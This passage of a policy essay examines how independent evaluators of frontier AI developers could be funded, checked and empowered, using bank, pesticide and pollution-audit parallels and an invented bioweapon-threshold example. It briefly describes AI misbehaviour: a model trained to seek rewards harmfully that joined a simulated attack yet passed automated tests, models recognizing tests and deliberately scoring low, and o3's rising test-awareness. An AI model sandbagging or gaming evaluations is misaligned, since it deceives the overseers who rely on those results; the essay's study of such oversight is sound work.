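A fund would also need to control what other work its evaluators do. A large developer has plenty of other work to offer them, so the side contracts that Chinese cities gave their pollution monitors are probably a close parallel. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping audits strictly separate from consulting.

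Mie and Rudén could spot the gaps in European pesticide dossiers only because the US regulator had its own list of studies. An evaluator of AI developers likewise needs a record of every test a developer ran, including those whose results the developer left out. AI companies could register important tests in advance, as pesticide makers now must in Europe. Brundage and colleagues also propose tracking how developers use their computing power. This could expose a hidden training run but might miss a discarded safety test, which needs far less computing.

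The evidence on resident examiners is mixed. On-site inspectors did not help at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of slides from a conference that Columbia's policy school (SIPA) held with a banking trade group, reports better results for bank supervision. In the research it summarizes, examinations made banks recognize losses sooner, and on-site work gave supervisors information that public data lacked. Stricter supervision also led to more and faster closures of failing banks, which saved the deposit insurer money but made credit harder to get.

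The consulting firm PwC (2025) argues that on-site examinations are backward-looking and take up staff time that could be spent watching for new risks. It cites the bank failures of 2023, before which supervisors had done a great deal of work without addressing the risks that mattered. Examiners of AI developers could have the same problem. Examiners also depend on political support. Seru (2026) reports in *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision* that the Federal Reserve has begun cutting staff and has made enforcement harder to justify.

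An AI oversight body could compare developers' scores with evaluators' scores on many tests and pool the results, as Behn and colleagues did for German banks. If the developers' scores nearly always indicated less risk, honest disagreement would be an unlikely explanation. But with only a few frontier developers to compare, a clear answer would take longer than it did with bank loans.

AI evaluators have no equivalent of a count of loan defaults to check a risk estimate against. They can still repeat a test, measure how long it takes to break a safeguard, or check what share of an agent's activity the company monitors. These checks verify the evidence for the estimate, but not the risk itself.

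AI is easier to test than dams in one respect, because developers can build a faulty model on purpose and see whether a test detects it. Charnock and colleagues describe a model that Anthropic trained to seek rewards in harmful ways. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, even though it was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face. An oversight body could plant models like this among ordinary ones and pay evaluators according to how many they detect.

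The power to act on an evaluation probably matters as much as its accuracy. Honest audits in Gujarat reduced pollution mainly at the plants that had most reason to fear punishment. None of the private designs lets an evaluator stop a release, so their effect depends on publicity, customers, insurers or a regulator.

### One claim under three arrangements

Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It writes 200 questions about laboratory problems and sets the danger threshold at 60 percent. (All the numbers here are invented.)

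In its own assessment, the developer tests the version it plans to sell. The model answers 96 questions correctly, or 48 percent, and refuses another 30, which the developer counts as wrong. The developer reports accurate figures, states that the model is below the threshold, and releases it without the extra safeguards.

Suppose the developer hires an auditor for a level 1 audit. The auditor switches off the filters that block dangerous requests and repeats the test. The model correctly answers 18 of the 30 questions it had refused, which raises its score to 57 percent. The auditor suspects that it would do better with a search tool and several attempts at each question, but the contract allows three weeks and specifies the developer's test. She also hopes to be hired for next year's audit. She accurately reports that the model scored below the threshold under the agreed conditions.

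In the third arrangement, a fund assigns an evaluator at random, pays him a flat fee and lets him choose the method. He gives the model a search tool and several attempts, and it scores 67 percent. A second team then repeats a random 40 of the 200 questions on the same saved version of the model, with the same settings. The evaluator knows in advance that some questions will be repeated, but not which ones. If he recorded 27 correct answers on those 40 questions and the team gets 26, he probably ran the evaluation. If the team gets 16, he needs to explain the difference.

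The back-check makes it risky for the evaluator to invent results or skip work. It cannot establish that 60 percent is the right threshold, or that a model that passes this test would help an amateur in a laboratory. If the model recognized the test and deliberately did badly, both teams would get the same misleading score. The fund would need a team with a different method or access to versions from earlier in training to look for that.

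The developer might also object that amateurs would not use the model so skilfully. This could be a fair point, but without a law or a binding agreement, the developer decides whether it is and can still release the model. A regulator with the power to delay the release could require the safeguards while the two sides argue.

### Trade secrets, money and staff

Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can use company laptops, leave documents on site and accept a waiting period before joining a competitor. Under these rules, evaluators might be less of a risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to leave for a competitor at any time. This answers the fear of leaks well, but secrecy still limits what the public can check, so the board or a regulator needs to see the full report.

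Developers may also fear that an evaluator's findings will end up in court, since a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. One possible concession is an exit clause, which would let the developer block publication but require it to disclose that an evaluation took place. Charnock and colleagues discuss this clause but recommend against giving developers this veto. They are right, because companies would use it mainly to block bad findings, and the published reports would then look too favourable, as published antidepressant trials did.

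The audits would be cheap for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on equipment, but the delay could cost it more than the audits themselves. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days and was given four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A developer that waited until its model was finished and then allowed 20 days instead of four would lose about three more weeks.

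Embedded evaluators could avoid much of this delay by testing the model during training. A legal requirement would also help careful developers, because competitors could no longer gain time by skipping the evaluation. Small companies have a stronger complaint about cost, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some might drop a product rather than pay for even a basic audit.

The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix than the shortage of money. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. If METR were still that size, the six people it has placed at Anthropic would be between an eighth and nearly a third of its staff. Random assignment achieves little if only two or three organizations can do the work, and rotation is difficult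 for the same reason.

Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, accrediting individuals as well as firms, and letting small specialist groups work under a lead auditor. They also warn that demand could grow too fast. If a law requires more audits than competent people can carry out, others will sell poor-quality audits.

### Goodwill, weak tests and false reassurance

Evaluators depend on developers for access even when they take no money from them. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

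A common fund would solve the payment problem, but a developer could still refuse access or give the evaluator only four days. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. That would deter refusals only if people read the report and care about it. A legal right of access would be more dependable, and the Illinois audits are a start toward one.

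Some researchers doubt that evaluators could learn enough even with full access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether test results apply outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that tests become less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of agents. Models may also recognize when they are being tested. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, the rate at which it mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent.

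These are good reasons to distrust a passing score, but they apply at least as much to developers' own tests. Poor methods therefore strengthen the case for looking at more than the final score. Embedded evaluators could examine earlier versions of a model, where bad behaviour may still be visible, and compare the model's test results with its behaviour in everyday use. Mallen also thinks evaluations have already produced fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

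An audit could still do harm if people trusted it too much. In finance, the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, though auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a level 1 conclusion, in which a three-week evaluation finds no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A company could easily shorten that to "independently audited" in its advertising.

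Stating an audit's level, the limits on the auditor's access and an expiry date would help careful readers, such as insurers and large customers, more than everyone else. An oversight body could also forbid developers to advertise an audit without stating its level, and publish how many planted faults each auditor missed.
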